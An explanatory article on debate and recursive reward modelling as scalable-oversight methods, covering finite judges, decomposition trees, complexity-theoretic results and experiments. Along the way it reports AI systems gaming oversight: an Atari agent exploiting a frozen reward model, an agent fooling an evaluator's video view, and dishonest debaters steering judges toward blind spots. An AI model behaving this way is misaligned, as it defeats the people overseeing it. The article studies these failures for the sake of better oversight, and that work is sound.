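# Verification by Finite Judges in Debate and Recursive Reward Modelling

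## What is a finite judge, and what counts as verifying a claim?

Debate and recursive reward modelling are methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results a person cannot evaluate alone. In a debate, two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems that have learned easier evaluation tasks help a person evaluate a harder one. Both methods date from 2018 and belong to scalable oversight, the search for accurate ways to supervise systems that know more or work faster than their supervisors. Both use AI to split the evaluation of a large claim into smaller and smaller claims until the judge can check one directly.

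When a computer can score an AI system's result, as in a game of Go, that score is the reward in training. Most useful work has no such score, so developers reward a system according to a person's verdict, or according to a model that predicts the verdict. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour was approved, including behaviour approved by mistake. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), an account of experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, mentions an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip the evaluator watched. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed.

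According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's errors where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. A reviewer who finds 95 per cent of the bugs in a colleague's code may therefore find a much smaller share in code from a system trained on that reviewer's approval.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, follow a debate about an AI-written pull request (a batch of proposed changes to a program) that is too long for its reviewer to read. A second AI system objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The system that wrote the code traces the function step by step. The objector picks one step, a call to a software library, and disputes what the library does. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the objector replies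 that the production environment runs a different version. The reviewer can settle this exchange by looking up the version number, having read almost none of the code. It is harder to tell whether this also settles the quality of the pull request, because that depends on why the debate ended up at that library and not somewhere else.

A finite judge is a person or model that decides whether to accept a claim but can examine only a small part of the argument for it. Judges have limited time. Barnes and colleagues gave theirs at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide, and capped each argument at 250 characters. Judges also have limited knowledge, which extra time does not always supply. In earlier trials by the same group, smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour, and who could interact with the debaters, still did not decide reliably. Judges can also answer only a limited number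 of questions. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use the example of a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and every passage matters. They look for a method that shows a human rater a fixed number of sentences however long the contract is, because paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example is infeasible.

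### Producing, checking, and checking with help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human judge can do. In the first kind, such as labelling a photograph, the person can show a system what to do. In the second, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good result, as with steering a robot with unfamiliar joints through a backflip. In the third and harder kind, the person cannot tell a good result from a bad one even on direct inspection. Machine code is an example for most people, and so is the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, because the effects come late. For such tasks the judge needs help, for instance from a system that points out flaws. But an alleged flaw may be spurious, and the judge may need help to see that as well.

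Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They note that this doesn't hold for a bare yes or no, which is as hard to check as it is to work out. They argue that requiring the system to explain its answer restores the advantage, because checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one.

The theorems about debate use exact versions of these distinctions from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. A computation runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual formal meaning of "feasible". P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take far longer.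 One problem in NP is deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponential time to find such a trip, but anyone can check a proposed one by following it.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Counting the primes among all numbers of up to *n* binary digits is one. The computer only has to hold the current number and a running total, but it may have to go through 2ⁿ numbers. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is another. (A still larger class, NEXP, allows proofs of exponential length that take exponential time to check.)

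Irving and colleagues match P to tasks that people can do themselves and NP to tasks whose results people can judge unaided. Judging with the help of a debate corresponds to PSPACE, provided the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question. They describe these results only as analogies, because they model the AI systems as having unlimited computing power and the human judge as a polynomial-time program.

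### Decomposition trees and aggregators

A decomposition tree consists of a claim, the sub-claims it splits into, their sub-claims, and so on. The judge never sees the whole tree. A sub-claim is a smaller claim whose truth bears on the truth of the claim above it. The width *q* is the number of sub-claims at each split, and the depth *d* is the number of levels of splitting. The claims at the bottom, which the judge is meant to check directly, are called leaves, and there are *q*ᵈ of them. A tree with width 10 and depth 6 has a million leaves, and a judge who spent ten minutes on each would need about 167,000 hours, or some eighty working years. A judge who follows a single path from top to bottom sees sixty sub-claims, ten at each of the six splits, and checks one leaf.

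Some trees take almost no work to construct. Suppose the claim is that a computation of a million steps ran correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues split it into one claim that the first half ran correctly and another that the second half did, then keep halving. After about twenty halvings, each claim covers a single step.

Every split needs an aggregator, the rule that determines whether a claim is true from whether its parts are true. For the halved computation the rule is "all must hold", but "most must hold" often suits empirical questions better. The choice of rule affects how hard an error is to find. Suppose a prover (the AI system that makes the claim and defends it) asserts every leaf of the million-leaf tree, and the top claim is false. Under "all must hold", there may be only one false leaf, and a judge who checks a leaf at random has a one in a million chance of finding it. Now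 suppose instead that each claim splits into ten parts, at least six of which must hold. A false claim then has at least five false parts, each of which has at least five false parts of its own, and so on down to at least 5⁶ = 15,625 false leaves. Random checks then find a false leaf at least once in 64 tries on average.

A majority can also be fragile. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine a claim that holds if most of 99 published papers support it. If the prover says that 50 do, one bad paper among them overturns the conclusion, but if the prover says that two thirds do, 17 of those 66 papers would have to be bad to overturn it.

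The rule has to be right for the claim, and the judge has to be able to see that it is. "The program works if every function works" fails when functions interfere with one another. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. In the formal version, Li and colleagues let the aggregator refuse any split whose validity a person cannot easily confirm, and the debater who proposed it loses at once. Simple rules also have trouble with evidence that is not independent. If forty of the 99 papers rest on one faulty dataset, counting them separately overstates the support. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post that accompanies the 2026 paper of that name, argues that debate and recursive reward modelling may not work in their existing forms, partly because neither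 has a good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

### Completeness and soundness

Verification requires both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the judge to accept a true claim. Soundness means that a false claim fails, or at least loses on average, whatever the prover does. Both are needed because a judge could avoid rejecting true claims by accepting everything, or avoid accepting false ones by rejecting everything.

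Most debate protocols name the prover Alice and her opponent Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) define completeness and soundness using probabilities *c* and *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. If the claim is true and Alice is honest, the judge accepts with probability at least *c* against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. If the claim is false and Bob is honest, the judge accepts with probability at most *s*, whatever Alice does. Soundness therefore depends on Bob, and a finite judge has no such guarantee when a false claim faces no competent objector.

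The gap between *c* and *s* need not be wide, because repetition widens it. With *c* at two thirds and *s* at one third, the majority verdict of 101 independent runs is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This result depends on the runs being independent, and a judge with a blind spot will give the same wrong answer in all 101.

### The judge as an oracle

To prove anything about such procedures, theorists replace the judge with an oracle, a black box that answers one small yes-or-no question in a single step. In the models of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a set of instructions in ordinary language serves as the computer program, and it queries this human-judgement oracle whenever it requires a human opinion. The judge's work is measured by the number of queries. The debaters may also query the oracle, but their queries represent what they learned about human judgement in training, so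 these queries take up no human time. After training, no human judges the debates, and users accept the first system's answer unless the second points out a flaw.

The black box rules out the methods behind the theorem IP = PSPACE, which shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning a single prover with unlimited computing power. Those methods need a mathematically precise task, down to the code of the checking procedure, and the theorem becomes false once the computation can consult a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover efficient checking by making two provers compete. Li and colleagues note that opening the box would mean something like reading the code that implements human judgement. They find that implausible but leave open whether a milder relaxation might help.

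The definitions also leave out the possibility that the judge is wrong. In the decomposition trees of Li and colleagues, the correct answer at a leaf is defined as the oracle's answer, so the judge cannot be wrong there. A theorem of this kind guarantees the verdict that the judge's own answers would produce if the judge went through every leaf, and that verdict is true of the world only if those answers are true.

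Random errors at the leaves are manageable, since the model can let the oracle answer with some randomness and the protocol can repeat the question. Systematic errors are worse, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce them. The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a judge who errs on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which ones, and discusses which questions that fraction is measured over. If it is measured over the questions people normally meet, the assumption gives little protection, because trained debaters may steer the debate towards unusual questions that the judge mostly gets wrong. A judge who is wrong on one in a thousand ordinary questions could be wrong at most of the leaves that debates reach.

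### Amplification and the two conditions

The idea of building a judgement out of smaller ones took three forms in 2018, and amplification is the simplest. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a person and a weak model. To answer a hard question, the person puts a series of sub-questions to copies of the model and combines the answers. The model is then trained to give the final answer directly. This makes it a slightly better assistant, so the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The sub-questions serve only to generate training data, and the finished model may solve the problem in a quite different way.

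Christiano and colleagues tested this on five algorithmic puzzles. One was to apply a reshuffling of 64 items many times, which can be split up because applying it 2*k* times is the same as applying it *k* times and then *k* times again. The models learned almost as fast as models that trained on the correct answers. The process needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. However, a hand-written program split the questions in place of a person, and they say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks. Accuracy also fell slightly from one level to the next, because a right answer at one level requires several right answers at the level below.

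Debate adds an opponent with an incentive to attack the answers, and recursive reward modelling uses the assistants to help a person score results. Both methods depend on two conditions.

The leaves of a decomposition must be checkable. Christiano and colleagues sketch how one might compare two designs for a city's transit system by splitting the question into parts such as costs, capacity, delays and risks. Some branches end in facts that a person could look up, such as what a comparable project cost, but others end in value judgements that can't be looked up, such as how to weigh disruption now against savings decades later.

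Verification also requires that a false claim lead to a false leaf that someone can find. If the aggregators are valid and the prover's claim at the top is wrong, the prover must be wrong about at least one part at the first split, about at least one part of that part, and so on down to a leaf. This guarantees that a false leaf exists, but not that anyone can tell which branch leads to it. Barnes and colleagues encountered very large arguments with a small flaw somewhere, where the honest debater could know that the flaw existed without knowing where it was. Under their rules, such an argument stood.

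## How can a debate reduce a large claim to one small check?

In the debate game proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each answer the same question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. One debater's win is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), so neither gains by leaving the other's false statement unchallenged. Training repeats the game many times, with one model playing both sides. A model that predicts the judge's verdicts can decide most of the debates. After training, a user can take the opening answer without running a debate.

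The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge might well have changed sides after each statement, so the debate continues even when the judge feels sure, and ends when one debater resigns because they have nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

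A full answer would compare the weather, beaches and cost of every possible destination. The debate follows only one line of argument, which is evidence about the rest only if both debaters chose their strongest arguments. The rules are therefore strict. If Alice drops Alaska on her second turn and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best place to go, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. In training, this teaches her to open with Hawaii. A debater also needs to refute only one of an opponent's arguments, however many the opponent made. Irving and colleagues think judges may need explicit instructions on this, since competitive debaters lose marks for leaving a point unanswered. A judge who has seen one of Bob's points exposed as misleading may still be tempted by another that sounded better.

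### Halving a computation

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a computer program, started from a known state of its memory, reaches a certain final state after 1,048,576 steps. The judge can check one step but not a million, so Alice must also state what the memory contained at the midpoint, after step 524,288. She is now claiming that the program gets from the start to her midpoint state in 524,288 steps, and from there to her final state in another 524,288. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice states the memory's contents at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until one step remains, which takes 20 rounds because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰. The judge runs that step. Alice wins if the result matches what she stated, and otherwise Bob wins.

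Suppose Alice's account of the run is wrong only at step 700,000. Bob first picks steps 524,289 to 1,048,576, then 524,289 to 786,432, then 655,361 to 786,432. After seventeen more rounds, only step 700,000 is left.

The judge can ignore the other 1,048,575 steps because Bob can lead the debate to a false step whenever Alice's claim is false. The aggregator here is "all must hold", so if her claim about a stretch of the run is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she gives. If Bob picks a false half at every split, the last step will be false too. If her claim is true and she gives the true midpoint, both halves are true, and she is still defending a true claim whichever one Bob picks. So if the last step is sound, either Alice was right or Bob picked the wrong half at some split.

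Computer scientists use the same procedure to outsource computations. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak verifier with several provers, one of them honest, to Feige and colleagues. Later protocols of this kind let a user delegate any computation to untrusted servers, and they are simpler and much more efficient than protocols for a single untrusted server. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), a referee uses binary search to find the one step that two parties dispute. The referee never reads the whole memory, because the parties exchange short fingerprints of it (hashes) and one party provides a log of what the disputed step read and wrote. The referee's work grows only logarithmically with the number of steps and the size of the memory. *opML* (2024) applies the same search to machine-learning computations, and a program on a blockchain checks the disputed instruction.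 All these systems reduce the referee's work, but the parties still have to run the computation themselves.

Halving also requires each step to have only one correct result. If a simulation includes random noise at every step and the question is what typically happens, Alice can choose noise that makes each step look plausible but leads to a very improbable final outcome. Bob then has no false step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the simulation deterministic again, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially where small differences grow quickly. They leave finding a natural debate protocol for such simulations as an open problem.

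### Counting primes

Counting works in a similar way, with addition as the aggregator. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are among the numbers of up to *n* binary digits. Alice gives a total and splits it into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that count in the same way.

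With *n* = 10, the claim covers the numbers below 1,024. There are 172 primes among them, 97 in the lower half and 75 in the upper. If Alice claims 173, her count for at least one half must be wrong, because the correct counts add up to 172. She might say 97 and 76. Bob then picks the upper half, which has 38 primes from 512 to 767 and 37 from 768 to 1,023. Alice says 38 and 38, so Bob picks the top quarter. After ten rounds the dispute has shrunk to one number, perhaps 1,001, which Alice has counted as a prime. The judge finds that it is 7 × 11 × 13, and Alice loses.

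For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the same debate takes 100 rounds, though the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers. The judge does a little addition and one test for primality, which a computer can do in polynomial time. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for numbers of *n* binary digits, or about 10¹⁵ here. An average over a large body of data calls for the same kind of debate, over smaller and smaller subsets. These subsets can be harder to describe than ranges of numbers, and the debaters must describe each one in terms that the judge understands.

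### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Let *H* be the polynomial-time program that stands in for the human judge. Without any debate, *H* can answer only the questions in P. If Alice may make one statement *x*, a question becomes "is there an *x* that makes *H* say yes?", and such questions make up NP. If Bob may reply with a statement *y*, it becomes "is there an *x* such that, for all *y*, *H* says yes?" Logicians write ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for all", so a longer debate about a question *q* corresponds to the formula

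∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … *H*(*q*, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Chess problems have this form. "White can mate in two" means that White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has a second move that gives mate. The order of turns matters because a later speaker can respond to what came before. If Alice and Bob each say 0 or 1 and Alice wins when they match, she can always win by speaking second, but she always loses to a competent Bob if she speaks first.

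For any fixed number of turns, such formulas define one level of the polynomial hierarchy. With a polynomial number of turns, debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* credits this result to Chandra and Stockmeyer's 1976 work, so it is much older than its use in AI safety.

Halving explains why every problem in PSPACE has such a debate. A program with *m* bits of memory has about 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must repeat a state and then loop forever, so a program that halts does so within about 2ᵐ steps. Halving the run *m* times leaves a single step. In each round, Alice states one midpoint, which takes about *m* bits, and Bob chooses a half. With 1,000 bits of memory, the run could last more than 10³⁰⁰ steps, but the debate takes about 1,000 rounds. In terms of the formula, there is a midpoint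 such that, for both halves, there is a further midpoint, and so on down to a step that *H* can check.

Debates of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE either. A computer can work out who wins by going through every possible debate one after another, reusing the same memory. This may take exponential time, but the computer only has to store the current debate and a note of the results so far for each turn in it.

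The theorem is that *optimal play* gives the right answer, and it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose the program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. In her first statement Alice must give the state of the memory after 2⁹⁹ of them. At a billion steps a second, running the program that far would take about 20 trillion years, and for programs in general nobody knows a shortcut. Bob has the same problem when he decides which half is false. If the program takes a million steps, both can simply run it, but the proof covers exponentially long runs only because it puts no limit on the debaters' computation. Protocols for debaters with limited computing power need other methods. Irving and colleagues don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They take the theorem to suggest that, at least in principle, debate could be limited by the strength of the models and their training rather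 than by the judge's ability.

The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about the last step, which is far from obvious for people. Irving and colleagues imagine a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. They keep debating until their disagreement narrows to one inference. The judge may not know what a "free functor" is, but could still see that if it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and if forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, then it is unique too. Alice cannot switch to attacking another line, because she has already said where the *first* mistake is. Even so, Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking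 logical statements whose words they do not understand. One debater might slip in a statement that sounds logical but has a flaw the other misses.

Some questions will also need more turns than the debate allows. Irving and colleagues would let a debater say so only if the debater can defend the claim. For example, a game may last longer than the 100 moves available in the debate. Alice says that nobody can settle it in time, and then plays to delay the end while Bob plays to finish quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable. Alice has to defend her claim this way because debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain.

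### A judge who sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues tried the game on recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. OpenAI calls this "the simplest possible visual task". The judges were small neural networks that never saw a whole image. The researchers trained one to recognise digits from six randomly chosen pixels that were not blank, and another from four, then kept both fixed during the debates. Two debaters saw the full image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six or four, depending on which judge was used. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose pixels that would mislead.

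Each debater chose its moves with a tree search rather than a trained model. The search tried 10,000 continuations per move and looked up how the judge would react, which comes close to perfect play against that judge. In one version, both debaters declared their digits before revealing any pixels, and the judge chose the digit that fitted better. The researchers ran this once for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any lie succeeded. In the other version, the liar declared nothing and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

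| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, no digits declared | Debate, digits declared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The rise from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because choosing between two declared digits is easier than choosing among ten. The middle column is the fairer comparison with the judge alone, since the judge picks from all ten digits in both cases. In that comparison, debate raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

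Declaring the digits also stops a liar from switching from one lie to another as the pixels are revealed. In four-pixel debates with no declaration, the honest debater won only 51.0 per cent of the time when moving first. A single line of argument can stand for the whole tree only if the debaters have to stick to what they said, which is also the reason for the rule against switching to Hawaii.

Most of the lies that succeeded were about eights and nines. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them. An 8 contains strokes that a 5 lacks, but the honest debater could not settle the dispute by showing the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

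The experiment is a narrow test of debate. The debaters had more information than the judge but did not reason better, and everything they showed was true. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game in ordinary language. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see. The players can say whatever they like, but each may reveal only one pixel per debate. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so he concedes the point if he doesn't. In informal play, the researchers found that lying was extremely difficult if the players knew what they were doing, but they ran no formal trial.

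### How many bits must the judge read?

The PSPACE theorem limits the judge to polynomial time, but the judge may still have to read a very long debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little the judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the debate can be as long as they like.

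Their basic method applies to any question that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one by a simple rule such as "both must be 1". Alice claims that the answer is 0 and writes down the output of every gate. If the true answer is 1, she must either write 1 at the last gate, which contradicts her claim, or give some gate an output that doesn't follow from its inputs. Bob writes down the number of the gate where this happens. The judge reads this number, the value Alice gave for the gate, and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, that is log₂ *s* + 3 bits. With 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 of them from Bob. Those 20 bits locate the error, as Bob's 20 choices do in the halving game, but here Alice writes out the whole computation in advance.

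The debaters could instead work back from the last gate, one gate at a time, which takes one bit per level of the circuit plus one more. This is fine for shallow circuits, but a circuit with 1,024 levels and about a million gates would take 1,025 bits, compared with 23 using a written record.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the method to the judge. Any problem in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, and a circuit of polynomial size can compute that judge's verdict. After the debate, Alice writes out the old judge's computation on it, gate by gate, and Bob points to a gate he says is wrong. The new judge checks only that gate. If *n* is the length of the question and the old judge's circuit has *n*ᶜ gates, the new judge reads *c* log *n* + 3 bits, which is O(log *n*), meaning at most a constant multiple of log *n* for large *n*.

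The converse also holds, so the questions that a judge can decide with O(log *n*) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial amount of advice, meaning a text that can depend only on the question's length. In the proof, a judge who reads *a* log *n* bits, choosing each in light of the earlier ones, has fewer than *n*ᵃ places where he might look. The debaters can skip any round outside these places, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The advice is a table of polynomial size that lists where the judge looks next after each possible answer.

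The same counting gives a lower limit. Suppose the judge must decide whether a string of 1,048,576 bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so each bit must be one the judge might read. With 20 reads, there are at most 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 places the judge might look, one fewer than the number of bits, so the judge needs at least 21 reads. A circuit of 1,048,575 gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, answers the question, so 23 reads are enough. Any question whose answer depends on all *n* bits needs Ω(log *n*) reads, meaning at least a constant multiple of log *n*. Randomness hardly helps, because a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log *n* − 3 reads.

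In the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of bits queried for an *n*-bit question is proportional to log *n*, with a constant that depends on the problem. They therefore overstate the result when they conclude that a million-bit question takes only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. If the original judge's circuit has *n*³ gates, their method takes about 63, which is still very few. It would also be hard to prove that any particular problem in NP needs much more than log *n* bits. A proof that one needs log *n* + 6 bits would show that it has no circuit smaller than 8*n* gates, and the best such lower bound they cite is about 5*n*.

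### What a count of bits leaves out

In an older paper, *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) prove that a judge who tosses O(log *n*) coins and reads a constant number of bits of a debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. They compare the judge to a voter too busy to catch more than a few moments of a debate between two candidates. The result is consistent with the lower limit of log *n* because it counts only the bits the judge reads from the debate, not those read from the question. The judge may also accept a false claim with some fixed probability.

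Condon and colleagues make so few bits sufficient by having the debaters write in a highly redundant code, which spreads any error over many places where a random check can find it. One layer of the code replaces a string with the parities (odd or even) of all possible selections of its bits. A computer can test one of these parity bits as easily as any other bit, but it would mean nothing to a person because it doesn't correspond to any statement about the subject of the debate.

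The number of bits read is also only one measure of a judge's limits. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, studies a judge who may read the whole debate but has a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses, however long the question is. The debaters simulate a machine that reads the question with several heads at once. One debater reports what every head sees, and the judge secretly follows a single head, chosen at random. The judge misses a lie about any other head, but the opponent can then concede the round and start again with a new random choice. With four heads, Gezer's formula gives 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses for an error of at most 1 per cent. Debates of this kind can decide every problem in P. The judge reads a very large number of bits but needs to remember very little.

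None of these measures accounts for how hard it is to evaluate what the judge reads. In the circuit debate, the final task is to compare three bits with the rule for one gate, and almost nobody would get that wrong. Suppose the disputed bit were instead the answer to "does this clause make the buyer liable for the seller's old tax debts?" The judge would still read only one bit, but checking it might take a lawyer a day, and two lawyers might disagree. The method that brings the count down to O(log *n*) also needs a circuit for the judge, so that Alice can write out what the judge would have computed, and nobody has such a circuit for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the count stays logarithmic when the judge is opaque, when the debaters have limited computing power, or when some of the queries are about human values.

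## How does recursive reward modelling help a judge evaluate?

Reward modelling trains a model to predict a person's judgement from examples, because nobody can write that judgement out as a circuit. A user looks at samples of an AI agent's behaviour and gives feedback, for instance by saying which of two attempts was better. The reward model learns from this feedback what the user approves of, then scores the agent's further attempts. The agent learns from these scores by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens whatever behaviour scores highly. The user doesn't have to demonstrate the task or work out which moves led to a good result.

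The reward model also saves the user labour. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent may need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game, and no user could comment on every move. They want users to give feedback throughout training, to correct the reward model when the agent finds a loophole in it. But this helps only if the user can tell a good result from a bad one.

For such tasks, Leike and colleagues propose training a series of agents. The user trains the first agent, A₁, to help evaluate the work of a second agent, A₂. The user can judge A₁'s results alone. With A₁'s help, the user judges what A₂ produces, and these judgements train A₂'s reward model. A₂ can then help the user evaluate a third agent, and so on. An agent might help by looking up background information, summarising large amounts of data, interpreting the other agent's internal workings, or solving a sub-problem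 for the user. In practice, Leike and colleagues would probably train all the agents together, so that each helper practises on the kind of work it will have to evaluate. The agents could be copies of one model.

### Judging a novel

One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Without help, the user would have to read a whole book to score an attempt. A helper summarises the plot and the characters' development, checks the spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. Each job concerns one aspect of the book and takes far less writing than a novel, and most educated people could do it.

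The user still decides how good the novel is. The helper can report that the hero disappears for six chapters, but the user judges whether that ruins the story and how much good prose makes up for it. The user's score then trains the novelist's reward model.

The user also has to train the helper, and must know a novel's plot to score the helper's summary of it. Reading the novel is worthwhile if the helper can later summarise thousands of others without supervision. If reading a whole novel is too much, further helpers can summarise single chapters. Researchers at OpenAI have summarised whole books in a similar way.

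The evaluation must also cover everything that matters. If no part of it checks whether passages come from existing books, an agent trained on the scores to write novels may well start copying, since copied prose flows nicely and contains few spelling mistakes. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a way to split up the evaluation while another looks for aspects the proposal leaves out. A user who would never have thought of plagiarism can still recognize that the evaluation should check for it when an agent points it out.

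### What gets split up

Recursive reward modelling splits up only the evaluation. A novelist, for example, can write the book by any method, and nobody has to know how to break novel-writing into steps.

In the amplification experiments described earlier, by contrast, the model uses sub-questions to produce the answer. Leike and colleagues illustrate this approach by asking how many pineapples there are in Denmark. A model that imitates an expert's reasoning asks how many people live in Denmark, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, and combines the answers. Under recursive reward modelling, an agent would give a number and an explanation, and helpers would check the parts of the explanation. The agent might have used import records, which the expert never considered, and the user can reward the agent if the explanation passes the checks.

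Leike and colleagues count both imitating expert reasoning and recursive reward modelling as amplification in a broad sense. They expect imitation to produce systems that are easier to interpret and trust, but it may not be competitive if the experts reason poorly. Recursive reward modelling only requires the user to judge results. The user may also comment on how the agent reached them, but this is difficult when the agent's internal workings are hard to interpret.

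### Plans and weaknesses

Suppose an agent proposes a 300-page plan for moving a hospital's patient records to a new computer system. A helper says the plan's largest weakness is that doctors would have no records if the new system failed in its first week. The user decides whether this weakness is real and how serious it is, then passes or fails the plan on that basis. The agent succeeds if the plan passes, and the helper succeeds if the plan fails.

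With ordinary reward modelling, the planner only needs a plan that the user will pass. With the helper, it needs more: there is a plan such that, for every weakness the helper could name, the user still passes the plan. In symbols, with *x* for the plan, *y* for the weakness and φ for the user's verdict, this is

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

The user may not know enough about hospital computers to judge the weakness. Another helper can then answer it, perhaps by pointing to page 212, which keeps the old system running for a month. The user only has to read page 212. The condition is now that there is a plan such that, for every weakness, there is an answer that satisfies the user:

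∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z)

A further helper could attack the answer, which would add another "for every". Each helper adds a quantifier, as each turn does in a debate. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) places recursive reward modelling with *n* steps at the *n*th level of the polynomial hierarchy, the same level as a debate with *n* steps.

The judge's task still differs between the two methods. In a two-step debate, as Saunders and colleagues describe it, people judge only the critiques, and the first model learns to give answers that attract no valid critique. In two-step recursive reward modelling, people judge critiques to train the critic, then judge the answer itself with the critic's help. The user can therefore reject the hospital plan for a reason the critic missed, but has to form a view of the whole plan, while a debate judge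 only has to settle one point.

The formula's "for every weakness" also assumes that the helper names a fatal weakness whenever there is one. Real helpers will miss some, and there may be flaws that no helper can find.

### Two assumptions about difficulty

Recursive reward modelling assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, and that helping to judge is easier than doing the task being judged. If the second assumption were false, the helpers would be as hard to train as the agent they help evaluate, and adding more of them would never reduce the problem to tasks a person can check.

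Confirming a bug that somebody has pointed out in a program is usually easier than finding it, which supports both assumptions. But Saunders and colleagues also give a case where the second fails. To evaluate a proposal for solving climate change, the user may need answers to complex economic questions, which may themselves depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. The helpers' tasks then lead back to the original subject without getting easier.

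An AI system that can produce good answers does not automatically become good at judging them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on correct final answers had become very good at mathematics contest problems but often accepted proofs with obvious logical errors. The researchers had to train a model specifically to check proofs, even though checking may be easier than proving in principle.

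### How errors build up

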